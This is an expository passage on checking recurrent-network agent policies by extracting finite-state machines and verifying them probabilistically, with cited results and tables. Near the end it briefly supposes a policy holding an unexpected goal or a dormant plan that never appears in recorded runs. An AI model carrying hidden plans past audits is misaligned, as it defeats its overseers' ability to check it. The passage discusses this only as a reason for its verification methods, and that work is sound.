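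### Proving what the machine will do

A table like this is small enough for a proof, given a model of the environment. Suppose the treasure is equally likely to be up or down, the cue is wrong in 5% of runs, and the wheels slip in 10% of steps, leaving the robot in place. To meet the specification, the robot must find the treasure with probability at least 0.9.

A verification program pairs each situation in the maze with each state of the machine. Let p be the probability of success from the last corridor cell when the machine remembers the correct side. The robot either slips and is in the same position again, or reaches the junction and turns correctly:

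p = 0.1p + 0.9 × 1, so p = 1

The same equation gives 1 for every earlier cell. If the machine remembers the wrong side, the probability is 0. The total probability is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so the machine meets the specification for a corridor of any length and any number of slips, which no set of test runs could establish.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) uses a verifier's results to repair a policy repeatedly. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an environment the agent sees only in part.) In the paper's small example, three places look identical, and a machine with one memory state that always goes up reaches its goal with probability 1/3, though the specification requires 0.9. The verifier identifies the situations where the machine fails. The procedure then trains the network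 on more data if the machine's choices there are close to random, or allows the machine more memory if they are definite but wrong, as in this example. With two memory states, the machine can alternate between up and down, and it meets the specification.

The method scaled to a navigation task with 160,000 situations, where it took more than two hours of computation to produce a machine with nine memory states that met its specification with probability 0.98. The extracted machines are not always the best possible. On a grid of 25 cells, the machine had an expected cost of 5.91, while a conventional solver found a policy with a cost of 5.42.

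### From the machine back to the network

The figure of 0.95 holds for the table in the modelled maze. It holds for the network only if the network behaves like the table, and for the real corridor only if the model of the maze is accurate.

Exact agreement between a recurrent network and a finite-state machine is very hard to establish. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a common type of recurrent language model is equivalent to a given finite-state machine. The proof applies to networks whose numbers have unlimited precision. On a real computer, equivalence can be decided in principle, but the auditor might have to search an extremely large number of states.

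A statistical link is easier to establish. Suppose the auditor tests the network and the machine side by side in 3,000 complete, independent simulated runs, and they always choose the same actions. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than 0.1% of such runs, and so that the network's chance of success in the modelled maze is at least 0.949. This bound applies only to runs drawn from the model.

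*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) compares two approximations of a network, one built by Angluin's algorithm L\* and one built by dividing the space of hidden states into regions. When the two classify an input sequence differently, the method runs the network on that sequence and corrects whichever approximation was wrong. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly, but the method found in under two seconds that the network also accepted an address without an @ sign. Random sampling found no new error in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues point out that even when the two approximations agree, both may still differ from the network.

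### Verifying the network directly

Verifiers can also work on the recurrent network itself, but Marzari and colleagues describe this as an open challenge. Most tools follow the network for a fixed number of steps while its inputs vary slightly. To cover all histories, a tool needs the set of hidden states that can occur, but the usual approximations also include many that can't.

Marzari and Marchesini tested their sampling method in a small navigation task on an agent with a GRU state of four numbers. The agent chose a forbidden action in 23.87% of hidden states drawn at random from the whole space, but in 1.42% of states that a classifier judged reachable. An exact calculation gave 1.44% and took nearly four minutes. With eight numbers it took about 18 minutes, and with 12 it hit the 45-minute limit, while sampling took a fraction of a second. The foraging agents' states had 512 numbers.

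Sampling gives weaker evidence about rare behaviour. For the agent with 12 numbers, the estimate was 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero or above 3%. More samples would not narrow the margin much, because it includes the classifier's 1.64% error rate.

### Using the machine instead of the network

The developer can discard the network after training and deploy the extracted machine instead, which removes the need to show that the two agree. The proof then covers the deployed system, though it still relies on the model of the environment.

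Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance is lost when finite-state machines replace recurrent policies. They trained recurrent policies and extracted machines with three memory states from them. They scored the networks by simulation and calculated the machines' scores exactly. Higher scores are better.

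| Problem | Situations in the model | Recurrent network | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rock sampling | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Communication network | 17,000 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| Evasion | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The losses are small, which suggests that these tasks need little memory, regardless of how much the networks stored. The machines' losses were larger on some harder problems, where one policy had to work in many versions of an environment. On one of these problems, Hudák and colleagues removed the restriction to a few discrete states and left the rest of the extraction network mostly unchanged. The network then matched the original policy, so the memory limit had caused the loss.

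A machine with only three memory states can still be hard to read. The evasion task has about 158,000 possible observations, so a full table has some 474,000 entries. A verifier can check every entry against a specification, but a person looking for an unexpected goal would have to know what to search for.

Extraction also tends to lose whatever the network does only rarely. The Breakout agent of Koul and colleagues scored 773, and its extracted machines scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machines never did, because the bottleneck reproduced that rare situation badly. A plan that stayed dormant throughout the recordings would probably be lost too, which is a reason to deploy the extracted machine instead of the network. But a robot's response to a fire alarm could also be lost, so the developer has to include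 emergencies in the recordings and the specification.
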